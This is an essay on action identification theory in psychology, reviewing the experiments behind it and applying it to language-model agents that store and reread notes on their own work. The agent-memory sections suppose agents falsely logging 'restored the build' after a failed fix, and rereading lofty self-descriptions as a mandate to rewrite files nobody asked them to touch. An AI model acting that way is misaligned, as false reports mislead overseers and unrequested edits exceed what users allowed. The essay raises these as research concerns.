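# Action identification theory and the upward drift of self-descriptions in people and language models

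## What does it mean to describe an action at a higher level?

Action identification theory, which the social psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner set out in the 1980s, is about how people describe their own actions and how those descriptions affect what they do next. An action has many true descriptions, some mechanical ("moving a finger") and some purposeful ("ringing the bell"). Vallacher and Wegner proposed that people tend toward the purposeful descriptions and fall back on the mechanical ones when they have trouble with an action. Software built on language models now also writes accounts of its own work, which raises the question of whether those accounts shift toward purposeful descriptions in the same way.

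Suppose a programmer changes one line in a file. An automated check that had been failing now passes, and the tools can again assemble the project into a running program (programmers call this the build). If a colleague asks her what she did, she has at least five answers:

- "edited line 40"
- "fixed a failing test"
- "restored the build"
- "kept the project healthy"
- "I am a guardian of code quality"

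A software agent (a language model run in a loop that lets it take actions and see their results) could make the same edit and write any of the same five lines in its log.

All but the last of these are act identities, meaning true descriptions of the same action. Vallacher and Wegner (1985), in *A Theory of Action Identification*, gave the example of a married man whom two acquaintances see kissing another woman in a restaurant. In the same act, he kissed her, greeted her, touched her with his lips, had a little fun and betrayed his wife of 15 years. They added that psychologists choose among such descriptions whenever they name an experiment. Textbooks classify Stanley Milgram's study as one of obedience because volunteers gave what looked like dangerous shocks when an experimenter told them to, but the volunteers were also flipping switches and moving their fingers.

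### The by-test

Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues (1984) gave a rule for ordering act identities in *The Emergence of Action*. Identity A is higher than identity B if it makes sense to say that a person does A by doing B. Low identities describe how someone does something, while high ones describe why, or with what effect. For example, a person cleans the house by washing the floors and prepares for guests by cleaning the house, so "preparing for guests" is the highest of the three identities and "washing the floors" is the lowest.

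Most of the programmer's answers pass the by-test. She fixed the failing test by editing line 40, restored the build by fixing the test, and kept the project healthy by restoring the build. Being a guardian of code quality fails the test because it is a trait, not something she did that afternoon by doing something else. "She guarded code quality" does pass, since she did that by keeping the project healthy. That sentence can be true of a single afternoon, while calling her a guardian also describes all her other afternoons.

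The test can show that one description is higher than another, but not by how much, and it can't rank every pair. Someone who opens a door may be going to work or letting in fresh air, but does neither of these by doing the other. Wegner and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked students to rate descriptions of "going to college". Ratings of low-level identities such as "taking notes in class" were fairly consistent with one another, with a reliability of 0.80, where 1 would be perfect consistency. Ratings of high-level identities such as "becoming independent of my parents" reached only 0.33. An act has roughly one set of mechanics but many possible higher-level meanings, so the researchers used the low-level ratings as their index.

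High-level descriptions are also easier to get wrong. Vallacher, Wegner and Frederick (1987) pointed out in *The Presentation of Self Through Action Identification* that a person can say "I fixed the wiring in the house" only if the wiring now works, whereas "I operated a screwdriver" is true either way. An agent that logs "restored the build" after a failed repair has written something false, and the by-test does not catch the error.

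Both ideas come from philosophy. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe argued that one action can have many descriptions and that the person acting may know it under some of them but not others. The by-relation goes back to Alvin Goldman, who built a theory of action on it in 1970. In his account, the relation holds in only one direction and carries through a chain of steps, so the programmer also restored the build by editing line 40.

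Anscombe's ordering is stricter than the by-test. Her central case is a man who moves his arm up and down to work a pump, to fill a house's water supply, and so to poison the people inside. Each later description gives an intention with which he does what the earlier one describes. The by-test also admits unintended effects. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, the same man may also be throwing a funny shadow on the rock behind him by moving his arm. Asking "Why?" repeatedly brings out Anscombe's order, since the answer is often a further description of the same action, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* notes. A questioner can therefore draw higher and higher descriptions out of someone whose conduct has not changed. This matters for language models because prompts may draw out higher descriptions in the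 same way.

### The three principles

At any moment a person has one act identity in mind, and it guides the action. Vallacher and Wegner called it the prepotent identity. The theory consists of three principles about it:

1. A person maintains an action in terms of its prepotent identity.
2. When a person can identify an action at both a higher and a lower level, the higher identity tends to become prepotent.
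3. When a person cannot maintain an action in terms of its prepotent identity, a lower identity tends to become prepotent.

Maintaining an action means keeping it going and steering it. A programmer who thinks of herself as editing line 40 can stop once she has saved the file, but if she thinks of herself as restoring the build, she has to keep working until the project runs.

Wegner and colleagues argued that people tend toward higher-level descriptions because these give more information about what is at stake in an action. They thought it would be shortsighted to go on thinking "throwing dice" when one could think "winning a million dollars". People move to lower-level descriptions when they fail to carry out the action with a higher one in mind. An unpractised cook who sets out to "cook a meal" may have to think about boiling water, or even about finding the kettle, before there is any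 meal. Once the water boils, the cook tends to return to the higher description. Over time, on this account, people move through such cycles toward the highest level at which they can still carry the action out. They may not return to the description they started from, and Wegner and colleagues ran experiments to see whether they could steer people to a new one.

These claims are about tendencies, and about what a person has in mind while acting. What the person tells others is weaker evidence of those thoughts. Vallacher and colleagues imagined a baseball star who responds to praise by saying that he just goes out and swings a bat. He may think of his play in far grander terms but not say so because he wants to look modest. The same caution applies when only a written description is available, as is usually the case with software.

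### From description to action, and back

Vallacher and Wegner pictured actions and descriptions as two parallel streams and asked how they might connect. In the *intent connection*, a description predicts a later action, as when someone thinks "I'll restore the build" and then does the things that restore it. In the *reflective connection*, an action predicts a later description, as when a person does something for a friend and realises only partway through that it is a favour.

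Older theorists had tended to pick one of these connections. Wegner and colleagues contrasted William James, who thought people plan first and act afterwards, with Sigmund Freud, who thought people often discover what they have been doing, and asked when each is right. They concluded that the two connections alternate. A description guides an action, the action reveals details or consequences, the person forms a new description from these, and the new description guides the next action.

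Actions may also predict later actions simply through habit, and descriptions may predict later descriptions. Vallacher and Wegner observed that if only the link between descriptions existed, a person who says "I'm planting a shrub" would probably say something similar later, but nobody would learn anything about what the person does. This is the first possibility to rule out with language models, because a model produces text by continuing the text it has been given. A flattering phrase in Monday's notes may well reappear in Tuesday's without affecting the work in between. Even if descriptions do predict actions, they may not cause them. The same instructions may lead an agent both to mention code quality in its notes and to edit carefully. Only an experiment that changes the notes and nothing else can show whether the notes affect the edits.

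Anscombe, making a different point, described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word, but they differ in what counts as a mistake. If butter is on the shopper's list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If he buys margarine and the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the detective's list. An agent's log starts out as a record, like the detective's list. If the agent later takes its tasks from the log, the same words become instructions, like the shopper's list, even if nobody decided to make that change.

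### Four changes that all pass for abstraction

People call each of the following changes "more abstract", and a text can undergo any one of them without the others.

The step from "fixed a failing test" to "restored the build" is a move to a *higher level* under the by-test. It is the only one of the four that counts as a rise in the theory's sense.

*Category generalisation* goes from individual cases to a rule or class. Du's (2026) survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, gives the example of an assistant whose user corrected the date format on January 5, January 12 and February 1. The assistant may then record only that the user prefers DD/MM/YYYY. This entry also covers dates that nobody has typed yet, but it gives no purpose for anything the assistant did.

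*Trait inference* means concluding what kind of agent somebody is from what they did. Vallacher and colleagues noted that we can infer little about a person who "jumped into the water", but that we readily credit someone who was "saving a drowning person" with courage. Redescribing the jump as a rescue raises the level, because one saves the person by jumping in, whereas concluding that the rescuer is courageous is trait inference. People infer traits more readily from higher-level descriptions, which is probably why they confuse trait inference with a rise in level.

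*Loss of detail* is the removal of particulars. Du describes an agent that repeatedly summarises its own history. An instruction never to call the production database directly survives the first summary but is gone by the third. The remaining text is more generic, but it may still be a list of mechanical steps.

General research on abstraction does not separate all of these. Reed's *A Taxonomic Analysis of Abstraction* distinguishes three senses of the word: having no material referent, keeping only some attributes of a thing, and applying to many instances. The second and third match loss of detail and category generalisation, but none matches the by-relation. Even senses that sound alike may be only partly related. A noun can name a broad category of things people can touch, as "furniture" does, or something specific that they cannot touch, such as a particular theory. *On abstraction*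 (Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli, 2020) compared how general a noun's category is with the degree to which people can perceive what it names, for more than 13,000 English nouns, and found only a moderate correlation.

The Linguistic Category Model, a scale that many psychologists use for descriptions of behaviour, treats several of these changes as one. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* (Beukeboom, 2025) illustrates its levels, from most concrete to most abstract, with "A hits B", "A hurts B", "A hates B" and "A is aggressive". Only the first step passes the by-test, since A hurts B by hitting B. The next two steps move to a state of mind and then to a trait. A text can therefore score as more abstract on this scale without adding a purpose to any act it describes.

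Engineers use "higher level" in their own way. In *From Storage to Experience*, Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the most advanced kind of agent memory as extracting a set of rules $K$ from a batch of similar trajectories, with the rules far shorter than the originals, $|K| \ll \sum |\tau|$. A trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence of what an agent observed and did in one session. They call the result decision-making at a higher level of abstraction. The rules must be short and widely applicable, which requires category generalisation and loss of detail, but they need not include anything about why the agent acted.

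### Notes that an agent reads back

A language model is a program that continues a given text. Its learned parameters normally stay fixed during use, so by itself it remembers nothing from one session to the next. Du imagines a debugging assistant that rediscovers the same folders every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. The usual remedy is a memory store, a collection of records outside the model. The agent retrieves the records that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input along with the current task. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the records are files that developers can inspect and roll back and that several agents can share. A reflection prompt is an instruction that makes the model draw conclusions from such records and save them for later use. Commercial products now do something similar. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed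 Agents* (2026) introduced a scheduled process named "dreaming", which reviews past sessions and memory stores, extracts patterns and curates what the agent keeps.

The worry is that an agent will treat a conclusion about its past work as guidance for future work. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes memory that becomes "silently authoritative", where passing interactions return as if they were legitimate prior knowledge. There is some evidence that stored text can influence an agent where it should not. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) filled agents' memories with preferences such as impatience or cost-consciousness, then set tasks to which those preferences did not apply. In all eight models they tested, the agents chose worse settings for their tools, at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral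 memories. Those preferences were stored for personalisation, so the study leaves open whether an agent's conclusions about its own purposes would have a similar effect. If they do, the wording of a note matters, because an agent that reads back "kept the project healthy", rather than a specific record such as "fixed a failing test", might take it for a standing job and start rewriting files that nobody asked it to touch.

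## How does a new higher-level description emerge from a low-level act?

Wegner and colleagues called it *emergence* when someone who has been thinking of an action at a low level adopts a new higher-level identity for it. Suppose a man leaving for work finds his front door stuck. For a moment he has to think about opening the door instead of about work. He may free it and leave as planned, but the air that rushes in may also remind him that he is letting in fresh air. If he takes this to be what he is doing, he may open a window too, deliberately airing the house although he had not set out to.

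Like the cook looking for the kettle, the man drops from a high-level identity to a low-level one when he runs into trouble, but he then rises to a different high-level identity. In this account, focusing on details pushes the original purpose out of his mind. If he had kept thinking "going to work", the gust of air would probably not have changed his plans. The researchers therefore predicted that people who are busy with the details of an action would accept a suggested new meaning more readily than people who still have a larger meaning in mind, even when the new meaning is quite unlike the old one.

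### Before and after the wedding

The first evidence came from a study of weddings. Wegner, Vallacher and Kelly asked people what one does in "getting married" and kept the 30 most common answers. They then telephoned people at various stages of getting married and asked how well each answer described it. A month before the wedding, people strongly endorsed "expressing my love" and similar descriptions. The day before, people most strongly endorsed practical descriptions, such as "hiring a photographer", "getting a special outfit" and "saying vows". A month after the wedding, people endorsed the practical descriptions less and more often endorsed a new high-level one, "getting problems".

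"Getting problems" passes the by-test, since a person can get problems by getting married. It is a higher-level description than "saying vows" but not a more flattering one. The theory predicts that descriptions will shift toward purposes and effects, and some effects are unwelcome.

The interviews fit the high-low-high sequence but, as the researchers acknowledged, don't show what caused it. People are dealing with outfits and photographers the day before a wedding, and some of them do have problems a month later, so the ratings may simply have reflected their circumstances. If so, couples who never thought about photographers would have arrived at "getting problems" just as often. The 1984 account also doesn't specify whether the interviewers called the same people each time, so it is unclear whether any one person went through the whole sequence. It gives no sample size either.

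To test whether attention to detail makes people more open to a new meaning, the researchers induced that attention and then offered the meaning. They did this in two experiments with 101 students in all.

### Going to college

The 61 students in Experiment 1 were taking introductory psychology at Trinity University and took part for extra credit. Each was randomly given a booklet. On the first page, some students had to list up to 20 things they do *as a result of* going to college, which drew out consequences such as preparing for a career. The others had to list up to 20 things they do *as a part of* going to college, which drew out details such as studying.

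To check whether the lists had worked, the next page asked students to rate ten descriptions of going to college, five of them low-level, such as "reading textbooks" and "walking around campus". On the low-level ratings, which could total from 5 to 35, the students who had listed details averaged 26.8 and those who had listed consequences averaged 23.8, a statistically significant but modest difference. Both averages were above the midpoint of 20, so the students who had listed consequences also thought the low-level descriptions fit college fairly well.

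The booklet then presented a short article, falsely attributed to *The New York Times*. In one version, a Dr. Ernest Wolfram had discovered that college graduates have sex more often, and enjoy it more, than similar people who did not attend college. In the other version, he had discovered the opposite. The researchers had invented Dr. Wolfram and his findings. They chose such an unusual claim to make the test hard. If students would accept this as a meaning of going to college, they would presumably accept more ordinary meanings too.

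The questions about college life on the last page included three that measured belief in the article. Students rated whether the results seemed accurate, whether they were true of students at Trinity, and whether their own sex lives would be about the same after college (the researchers reversed the scoring of the last). Each rating ran from 1 to 7, so the total could range from 3 to 21, with higher totals meaning more belief.

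Among students who had listed details, belief averaged 11.9 for the article on improved sex lives and 11.4 for the article on impaired ones. Among students who had listed consequences, the averages were 10.9 and 8.3. The type of list had a significant overall effect on belief, F(1,57) = 4.99, p < .05. (F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and p < .05 means that chance alone would produce an effect this large less than one time in twenty.) Neither the article students read nor their sex made a significant difference.

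The best feature of this design is its use of two opposite articles. Listing details made students more receptive to both the good news and the bad news. If it had merely put them in a better mood about college, they should have believed the good news more and the bad news less.

However, all four averages fall below the scale's midpoint of 12. The students who concentrated on details were close to neutral and the others were more sceptical, although Wegner and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the first group "came to agree" with the article. The gap between the two kinds of list was about 2 points on a scale with a range of 18, and the published figures are compatible with a true gap of about 0.2 to 3.9 points. The gap was 3.1 points for the article on impaired sex lives and 1.0 for the other, but this unevenness could be chance.

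It is also unclear whether the three questions measured emergence. An emergent identity is supposed to become the description a person has in mind while acting, but the students only rated the accuracy of a research finding. Someone can accept that graduates have less sex without ever thinking "I am impairing my sex life" during a lecture. Accepting the finding may be a step toward that thought, but the experiment did not measure whether students went on to have it.

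As further evidence, the researchers cited a correlation of .27 across all the students between their ratings of the low-level descriptions and their belief in the article. This correlation is weak, accounting for about 7% of the variation in belief. It may also partly reflect some people's tendency to agree with questionnaire items regardless of content. The researchers adjusted the ratings in their second experiment to reduce the influence of this tendency, but not in this one. The reversed question would have removed only some of the bias.

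### The commitment objection

Wegner and colleagues themselves raised a rival explanation, based on the psychologist Charles Kiesler's theory of commitment, that people tend to stand by what they have put on record. A student who has just written that she goes to college to prepare for a career has, in a small way, committed herself to that meaning, and may then reject an article that proposes a different one, whereas a student who has written "taking notes" has made no commitment that the article contradicts. On this explanation, writing down consequences made some students less open to a new meaning, and thinking about details made no one more open.

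A third group of students, who read the article without making any list, could have helped to separate the two explanations. If attention to details makes people receptive, the students who listed details should have believed the article more than this group did. If commitment alone explains the result, they should have believed it about as much as this group, and only the students who listed consequences should have believed it less. The experiment had no such group, and the researchers conceded that they could not rule the objection out. The averages don't help to settle it either, because a score just below neutral might be what anyone would give to an odd article about sex and college.

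The researchers replied with the coffee experiment. Its participants did not list or rate descriptions of what they were doing before the researchers suggested a new one, so they had no earlier answers to defend.

### Drinking coffee

Forty students who drank coffee every day came individually to the laboratory for what was supposedly a study of coffee's physiological effects. The experimenter served each student coffee and explained that the cup was especially safe to use near electrical equipment. Some got an ordinary cup and saucer from the campus cafeteria. The others got a cup fastened on top of a tin can full of rocks. Together, the cup and can were about 20 centimetres high and weighed half a kilogram, which was meant to make them awkward to use. All the coffee was decaffeinated, so caffeine could not affect the results.

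The researchers expected people drinking from an awkward cup to think about lifting and swallowing rather than about waking themselves up. They checked this with a separate group of 32 students, because asking the main participants might have committed them to an answer. Each student drank from an awkward or a normal cup, then rated 30 descriptions of drinking coffee. Low-level descriptions such as "putting a cup to my mouth" received 55% of the total ratings from people with the awkward cup and 43% from people with the normal cup, t(30) = 2.79, p < .01. "Getting nervous" and related descriptions received 7% with the awkward cup and 13% with the normal one, and "promoting my caffeine habit" received 8% and 12%. These lower shares are not really separate evidence, since when one share of a total goes up, the rest must come down. But the researchers found much the same pattern in the raw ratings,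 so the cups probably had the intended effect.

After a participant in the main experiment finished the coffee, the experimenter attached electrodes to one hand and handed over a questionnaire on the "effects of coffee". It came in two versions, each with 17 statements. The statements in one version described coffee as making a person seek stimulation, such as "Coffee makes me want to go out and do things", and those in the other described it as making a person avoid stimulation. For example, the statement about music was that coffee made the participant enjoy "loud, exciting music" in the first version and prefer "soft, restful music" in the second. Participants could only rate how certain they were of each effect, from "uncertain" to "certain", which gave them little chance to deny it.

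The experimenter then said that he was going to measure reactions to recorded music. He gave the participant headphones and a volume knob and asked for a comfortable listening level. Over the next eight minutes he secretly noted the setting at five points. Most participants (over 85%) adjusted the volume at least once. These were the average settings, on a scale from 1 (very soft) to 7:

| Coffee makes me... | Normal cup | Awkward cup |
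|---|---|---|
| seek stimulation | 4.22 (10 people) | 5.47 (8 people) |
| avoid stimulation | 5.20 (9 people) | 4.03 (13 people) |

Among people who had struggled with the awkward cup, those who had read that coffee makes them seek stimulation listened at a higher volume than those who had read that it makes them avoid stimulation, as the theory predicts, t(36) = 2.40, p < .05. The questionnaire's effect also depended on which cup people had used (interaction F(1,36) = 8.16, p < .01). Annoyance with the cup might change how loud someone plays the music, but it's hard to see why annoyance alone would raise the volume after one questionnaire and lower it after the other.

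According to the theory, people with normal cups already had a high-level identity in mind and should have ignored the suggestion. But those who had read that coffee makes them seek stimulation set the volume almost a full point lower than those who had read the opposite. This difference was not significant (the published figures imply a t of about 1.6, and it needed to be slightly over 2), but it contributes to the interaction, which measures how far the questionnaire's effect differs between the cups. The effect was +1.44 points with awkward cups and −0.98 with normal ones, a difference of 2.42, so about two-fifths of the interaction came from behavior the theory doesn't predict. If the normal-cup groups had set equal volumes, the same amount of scatter would have given an F of about 2.9, which is not significant.

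After the "seek stimulation" questionnaire, people with awkward cups chose a higher volume than people with normal cups, t(36) = 2.08, p < .05. After the "avoid stimulation" questionnaire they chose a lower one, but that difference just missed significance (p < .06). The normal-cup groups widened both gaps because their volume choices tended in the opposite direction from the questionnaires. The cleanest evidence in the study is therefore the comparison between the two awkward-cup groups, which is based on 21 people.

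### Did a new description cause the change in volume?

According to the theory, the awkward cup makes people think about details, so they accept that by drinking coffee they are making themselves seek (or avoid) stimulation, and they then act on this new description when they set the volume knob. The questionnaire answers give some idea of whether they accepted it. Overall, people with awkward cups were not significantly more certain of the effects of coffee than people with normal cups. On the statement about music alone, they averaged 2.43 against 1.74, a borderline difference (p < .09). Both averages are nearer to "uncertain" than to "certain" on a scale from 1 to 5.

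So the evidence for a change in behaviour is stronger than the evidence for the change in belief that is supposed to explain it. Wegner and colleagues reasonably pointed out that many of the statements were extreme, because they were meant to push people toward an identity, and that few people would say they were certain that coffee made them want to smell strong odours. People may also act on a suggestion that they wouldn't endorse on paper. But the paper doesn't report whether the participants who were most certain about the music moved the knob furthest in the suggested direction, which would have tested more directly whether the change in belief explains the change in behaviour.

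The statement about music causes another difficulty. The researchers included it to hint that the volume knob would be a good way to act on the new identity, so nobody had to reason from "I am seeking stimulation" to "so I will turn this up". People may have acted on the questionnaire's mention of loud music without ever adopting the broader description. Running the experiment without that statement would show whether the high-level identity can guide an action by itself.

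The man with the stuck door continued the same action under a new description, but the coffee drinkers had finished their coffee before any of them touched the knob. If a new identity did carry over from the coffee to the music, it affected what people did next in a different activity, rather than only relabelling what they had already done. That would be a stronger result than the theory needed, so a replication with a larger sample would be welcome.

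The coffee experiment is a fairly good reply to the commitment objection. Participants put themselves on record by filling in the questionnaire, and someone who has just agreed that coffee makes her enjoy loud music may feel some pull to be consistent. But people with normal cups filled in the same questionnaire, so this kind of commitment can't by itself explain why the cup made a difference. Commitment may still explain some or all of the result in the college experiment, even if something else was at work with the coffee.

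### Guessing what the experimenter wants

People in psychology experiments sometimes guess what the researcher hopes to see and act accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Participants in the coffee study could easily have connected the question they had just answered about coffee and loud music with the headphones and volume knob they were then given. The experimenter recorded the settings in secret, which reduces the risk, but participants could still have tried to do what they thought was expected without knowing exactly which measurement mattered.

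Both cup groups had this opportunity, so a demand effect can explain the results only if the awkward cup made it stronger. It might have, because a cup attached to a can of rocks can make people wonder what a study is really about and look for clues. The researchers could have tested for this with a third cup that looked just as strange but was easy to drink from. If the strangeness mattered, that cup would have had the same effect as the can of rocks. They could also have asked participants afterwards what they thought the study was for, but the paper mentions no such question. The experimenter served the coffee, so he also knew which cup each person had and may have treated people differently without meaning to.

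A demand effect is less plausible in the college experiment. Everyone read an article in the same format and answered the same questions, and it's not obvious why students who had listed details would be more eager to please. A more likely alternative is that the students who had listed consequences were better prepared to judge the article. After spending several minutes thinking about what college leads to, and writing down nothing about sex, a student may find Dr. Wolfram's claim surprising. This is close to the theory's own explanation, in which an existing high-level meaning interferes with a new one, but it requires only ordinary critical thinking.

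The samples were also small, with between 8 and 13 people in each cell of the coffee experiment. The volume difference between the two awkward-cup groups was 1.44 points, but the data are compatible with a true difference anywhere from about 0.2, which would hardly matter, to 2.7, which would be one of the larger effects in social psychology. Several of the key results also have p-values just under or just over .05, and results like these often fail to replicate in other laboratories.

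Neither experiment appears to have a direct replication, although one may exist in an obscure journal or a file drawer. The original researchers did report a related result two years later. In the first experiment of a 1986 paper, Wegner, Vallacher, Kiersted and Dizadji used the act of taking part in a psychology study, which people came to see as either altruistic or selfish, depending on what the researchers suggested. These are more natural meanings than a changed sex life, because a student who takes part for credit is helping someone and also getting something out of it. That makes the result easier to believe, but it comes from the same research group and uses the same basic method. (The paper's other experiment used feedback about personality and belongs with the question of how people form a view of themselves.)

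Later writers have nonetheless treated the finding as established. *Dysregulation in level of goal and action identification across psychological disorders*, a review that applies the theory to mental illness, cites evidence that people who think of their behaviour in concrete terms more readily accept a more abstract identity "made available by the context". This wording is careful in one respect, since it describes people accepting a meaning from somewhere else.

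### Do people rise without a push?

In both 1984 experiments, the researchers induced the low-level state with a list or a cup, then supplied the new meaning with an article or a questionnaire. The results therefore bear most directly on openness to suggestion. Action identification theory also claims that people tend to move to higher-level descriptions on their own. Testing this would require having people think about the details of an action, suggesting nothing, and later finding out how they describe it. Neither experiment did this. The wedding interviews come closer, since nobody urged "getting problems" on the newlyweds, but the phrase still came from the interviewers' list.

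Wegner and colleagues thought that daily life would provide both conditions without a psychologist's intervention. Ordinary difficulties would turn people's attention to the details of what they were doing. They suspected that people find a low-level understanding so dull that they will escape it any way they can, and that the slightest hint from memory or their surroundings is enough to suggest a higher-level one. This may be right, but it was only a suspicion, and it is the part of the theory that matters most for deciding whether descriptions drift upward by themselves.

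A higher-level description can also emerge without any suggestion. *Functional Synchronization*, a later restatement of the theory, describes a novice tennis player who thinks about adjusting her position and swinging the racket. As these movements come together into effective play, she begins to think of her actions as "playing tennis" or "getting exercise". These descriptions were available to her all along, but she has only now become skilled enough to use them. The 1984 experiments don't test whether skill has this effect, since all the participants already knew how to attend college or drink coffee.

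The researchers chose experienced people because they expected emergence to be strongest with familiar actions. A person who has drunk coffee every day for years rarely thinks about the mechanics and has a settled idea of what the coffee is for. An awkward cup temporarily removes that idea. A new one can then take its place and last, because the person is skilled enough to keep drinking without returning to the details. Beginners are already thinking about the details, so they should accept a new meaning quickly, but they will soon lose it when the action gives them trouble. A simple experiment could test this prediction by giving the same suggestion to novices and experts, but the 1984 paper included no novices.

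If the prediction is right, it could be used to change how heavy smokers see their smoking. Telling them that they are killing themselves rarely has any effect, even though the description passes the by-test and may well be true. Wegner and colleagues thought this was because the smoker already has a high-level identity for smoking and has to accept a new one while he still holds the old one. They suggested getting him to think about the details first, which might remove the old meaning long enough for him to accept the new one, but they did not try this with smokers. The same method could also make people accept false descriptions, since the students in their experiments were open to false claims about their sex lives.

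The researchers saw a benefit in emergence even when nobody is trying to change a habit. People need ideas about what to do next, and imagination alone would supply many that they couldn't carry out. When someone arrives at a description by reinterpreting a past action, they have already done the thing it describes. The man who discovered that he was letting in fresh air now knows a way to air the house. On this view, making sense of past behaviour gives people a stock of workable plans.

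But the new description may have little to do with why the person acted. Wegner and colleagues illustrated this with psychoanalysis. Suppose a patient started something with a clear purpose, became absorbed in the details and forgot the purpose. When the analyst later offers an insight into the real motive, the patient may be rediscovering what he originally had in mind, or he may be adopting an emergent identity that makes sense of the details but misses the original purpose. Both would fit what he remembers doing, so to know which he has, he would need evidence from before the action, such as a note of what he meant to do.

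## What keeps people from drifting upward without limit?

If people always took the higher of two available descriptions, a man letting in fresh air could come to see himself as protecting his health, and then as making the most of his life. Each step passes the by-test. Action identification theory predicts a limit to this climb, because people who can't carry out an action with a high-level identity in mind fall back to a lower one. Vallacher, Wegner and Somoza argued in *That's Easy For You to Say* (1989) that the description a person ends up with is a compromise between wanting to understand what the action means and wanting to do it well.

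### A series of sales calls

The cook looking for a kettle goes through a single dip. When someone repeats an action many times, the theory predicts a series of dips that eventually settles. Take a new salesman who makes his first call with the idea of proving himself, loses his place and forgets the price. On the next call he thinks about reading out the opening line and waiting for an answer. Once that goes smoothly he begins to think of himself as explaining the product, and then as making a sale, until a customer raises an objection he can't answer and he returns to the script. After each drop, some part of the call needs less of his attention than before, so he can hold a higher description for longer. (Psychologists call it automaticity when a skill runs with little or no attention.)

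The level at which he settles should rise as he improves and fall if the company gives him an unfamiliar product. Edward Watkins similarly argues in *Dysregulation in level of goal and action identification across psychological disorders* that an experienced driver in a snowstorm, like a learner on any road, does better to think about handling the car.

This brake works only when something goes wrong. Someone whose front door locks easily can think of himself as turning a key, securing the house or protecting his family, and the lock will turn whichever he chooses. The theory therefore sets hardly any upper limit for easy actions. People also have to notice that something has gone wrong, which gets harder as the description gets higher, so the brake may be weakest for the highest descriptions. Watkins observes that people can more easily judge whether they have kept their desk clean than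 whether they have become more organised.

### Which actions are hard to maintain?

Vallacher and Wegner proposed five maintenance indicators, properties of an action that should predict how much trouble people have in keeping it going:

- difficulty, or how hard the action is to do
- familiarity, or how used to it people are
- complexity, or how many different ways there are of doing it
- enactment time, or how long it takes to do
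- learning time, or how long it takes to learn to do well

Action identification theory predicts that people will describe an action at a lower level when it is hard, unfamiliar, complex, slow to do or slow to learn. Vallacher and Wegner's 1987 review, *What Do People Think They're Doing?*, reports a test of this prediction with 25 everyday actions. For each action, 274 people chose between a lower-level and a higher-level description. Another 50 people rated the actions on these five properties, and the researchers combined the ratings into an index of difficulty.

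On average, people chose the higher description 66% of the time. They chose it less often for the more difficult actions, with a correlation of −.39 between the index and the level of description. Both results are in the predicted direction, but the evidence for the second is weaker than one would expect from the number of participants. Different people did the choosing and the rating, so the correlation has to be calculated across the 25 actions. With 25 cases, it would need to reach about .40 to be significant by the usual two-sided standard. The data are compatible with a true correlation from about zero to −.68.

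The 66% also needs some care because the researchers left out higher-level options that were unpleasant or unexpected. A description like "getting problems", which newlyweds endorsed in the wedding interviews, would not have been on the list. The figure therefore shows that people usually prefer a pleasant, familiar purpose to a list of movements. It doesn't show how often they would choose an unwelcome higher-level description, and it would probably have been lower if the options had included some.

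The 25 actions became the items of a questionnaire that Vallacher and Wegner published in 1989. According to the UBC Sauder business school's guide, *Behavior Identification Form (BIF)*, the questionnaire measures how individuals differ in their usual level of description. For example, respondents choose between "chewing and swallowing" and "getting nutrition" as a description of "eating". Watkins reports that people who habitually choose the higher descriptions are less impulsive and make fewer errors in their actions. This fits the idea that competent people are free to think about purposes, although thinking about purposes might also make people more consistent.

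### Making an easy action hard

Voting differs from eating in many ways besides difficulty, so a correlation across actions can't show that difficulty itself lowers the level of description. A better test keeps the action the same and makes it harder, as Wegner and colleagues did with the awkward coffee cup. The 1987 review described a similar study in which people ate Cheetos, a puffed corn snack, with their fingers or with chopsticks. Those who used chopsticks favored mechanical descriptions more, such as putting food in their mouths, and descriptions such as reducing hunger less.

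This supports the third principle, but chopsticks also change what there is to describe. Someone who struggles to pick up a Cheeto with chopsticks moves their hands much more than someone who uses their fingers, and may simply be reporting that. Testing people who use chopsticks every day could help separate these explanations. They would make the same hand movements with little trouble, so the theory predicts that they would describe the act in higher terms.

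In *What am I doing?*, Potts and Carlson (2021) had participants memorise sequences of letters and report them by moving a cursor to targets, a task modelled on typing. The researchers separately made the aiming harder by using small targets and the remembering harder by changing the sequences repeatedly. Both kinds of difficulty affected how people identified the action, though the researchers noted some differences from earlier studies. The design is useful because real tasks can be hard at several levels at once, and thinking about her fingers doesn't help a typist who has forgotten what she meant to write.

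### Beginners and experts

If difficulty keeps people's descriptions of an action at a low level, practice should allow higher-level ones. The 1987 review tested this with 116 people who had varying amounts of experience at tennis, karate, playing the piano, writing or a video game. In all five activities, the more experienced people endorsed low-level descriptions less. Three of the five correlations were significant. They ranged from −.17 to −.56, so experience accounted for between about 3% and 31% of the variation in low-level description, depending on the activity. If the five groups were of similar size, each had only about 23 people, so the differences between activities may not mean much.

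The study compared different people at one time rather than following them as they learned. People who think of playing the piano as pressing keys may give it up, which would leave the experienced group full of people who had thought about music from the start. A straight-line correlation may also miss part of what the theory implies. People usually take up karate for a purpose such as self-defence, and think about moving their feet only after they find they can't yet defend themselves. If so, the level of identification should be high before the first lesson, low for some time afterwards, and high again with skill.

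People don't always describe a task at the highest level available when they do well at it, or at a lower level when they do badly. In *Determinants of the Action Identification Level and its Influence on Self-Control*, Dewitte and Lens (1999) gave 475 first-year students a word association task and manipulated how competent the students felt at it. Those who felt competent described the task at intermediate levels, while those who felt incompetent described it at both low and high levels. Perhaps some of the struggling students turned to the details while others wondered why they were doing the task at all. Students also persisted longer at this unattractive task when they thought about it at an intermediate level, concentrating on the instructions and ignoring both the details and their reasons for taking part.

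Vallacher and Wegner did not publish the 25-action, chopsticks or five-skills studies as separate articles. The first two come from unpublished data and are known through the pair's 1987 review, which refers readers to the mastery chapter of their 1985 book for the skills data. The results may still be right, but the people who proposed the theory also chose which of their unpublished findings to report.

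### Too high and too low

According to the theory, people change their description of an action when they have trouble with it. Each action also has a best level of description for each person, and people perform worse when they think about the action at a higher or lower level.

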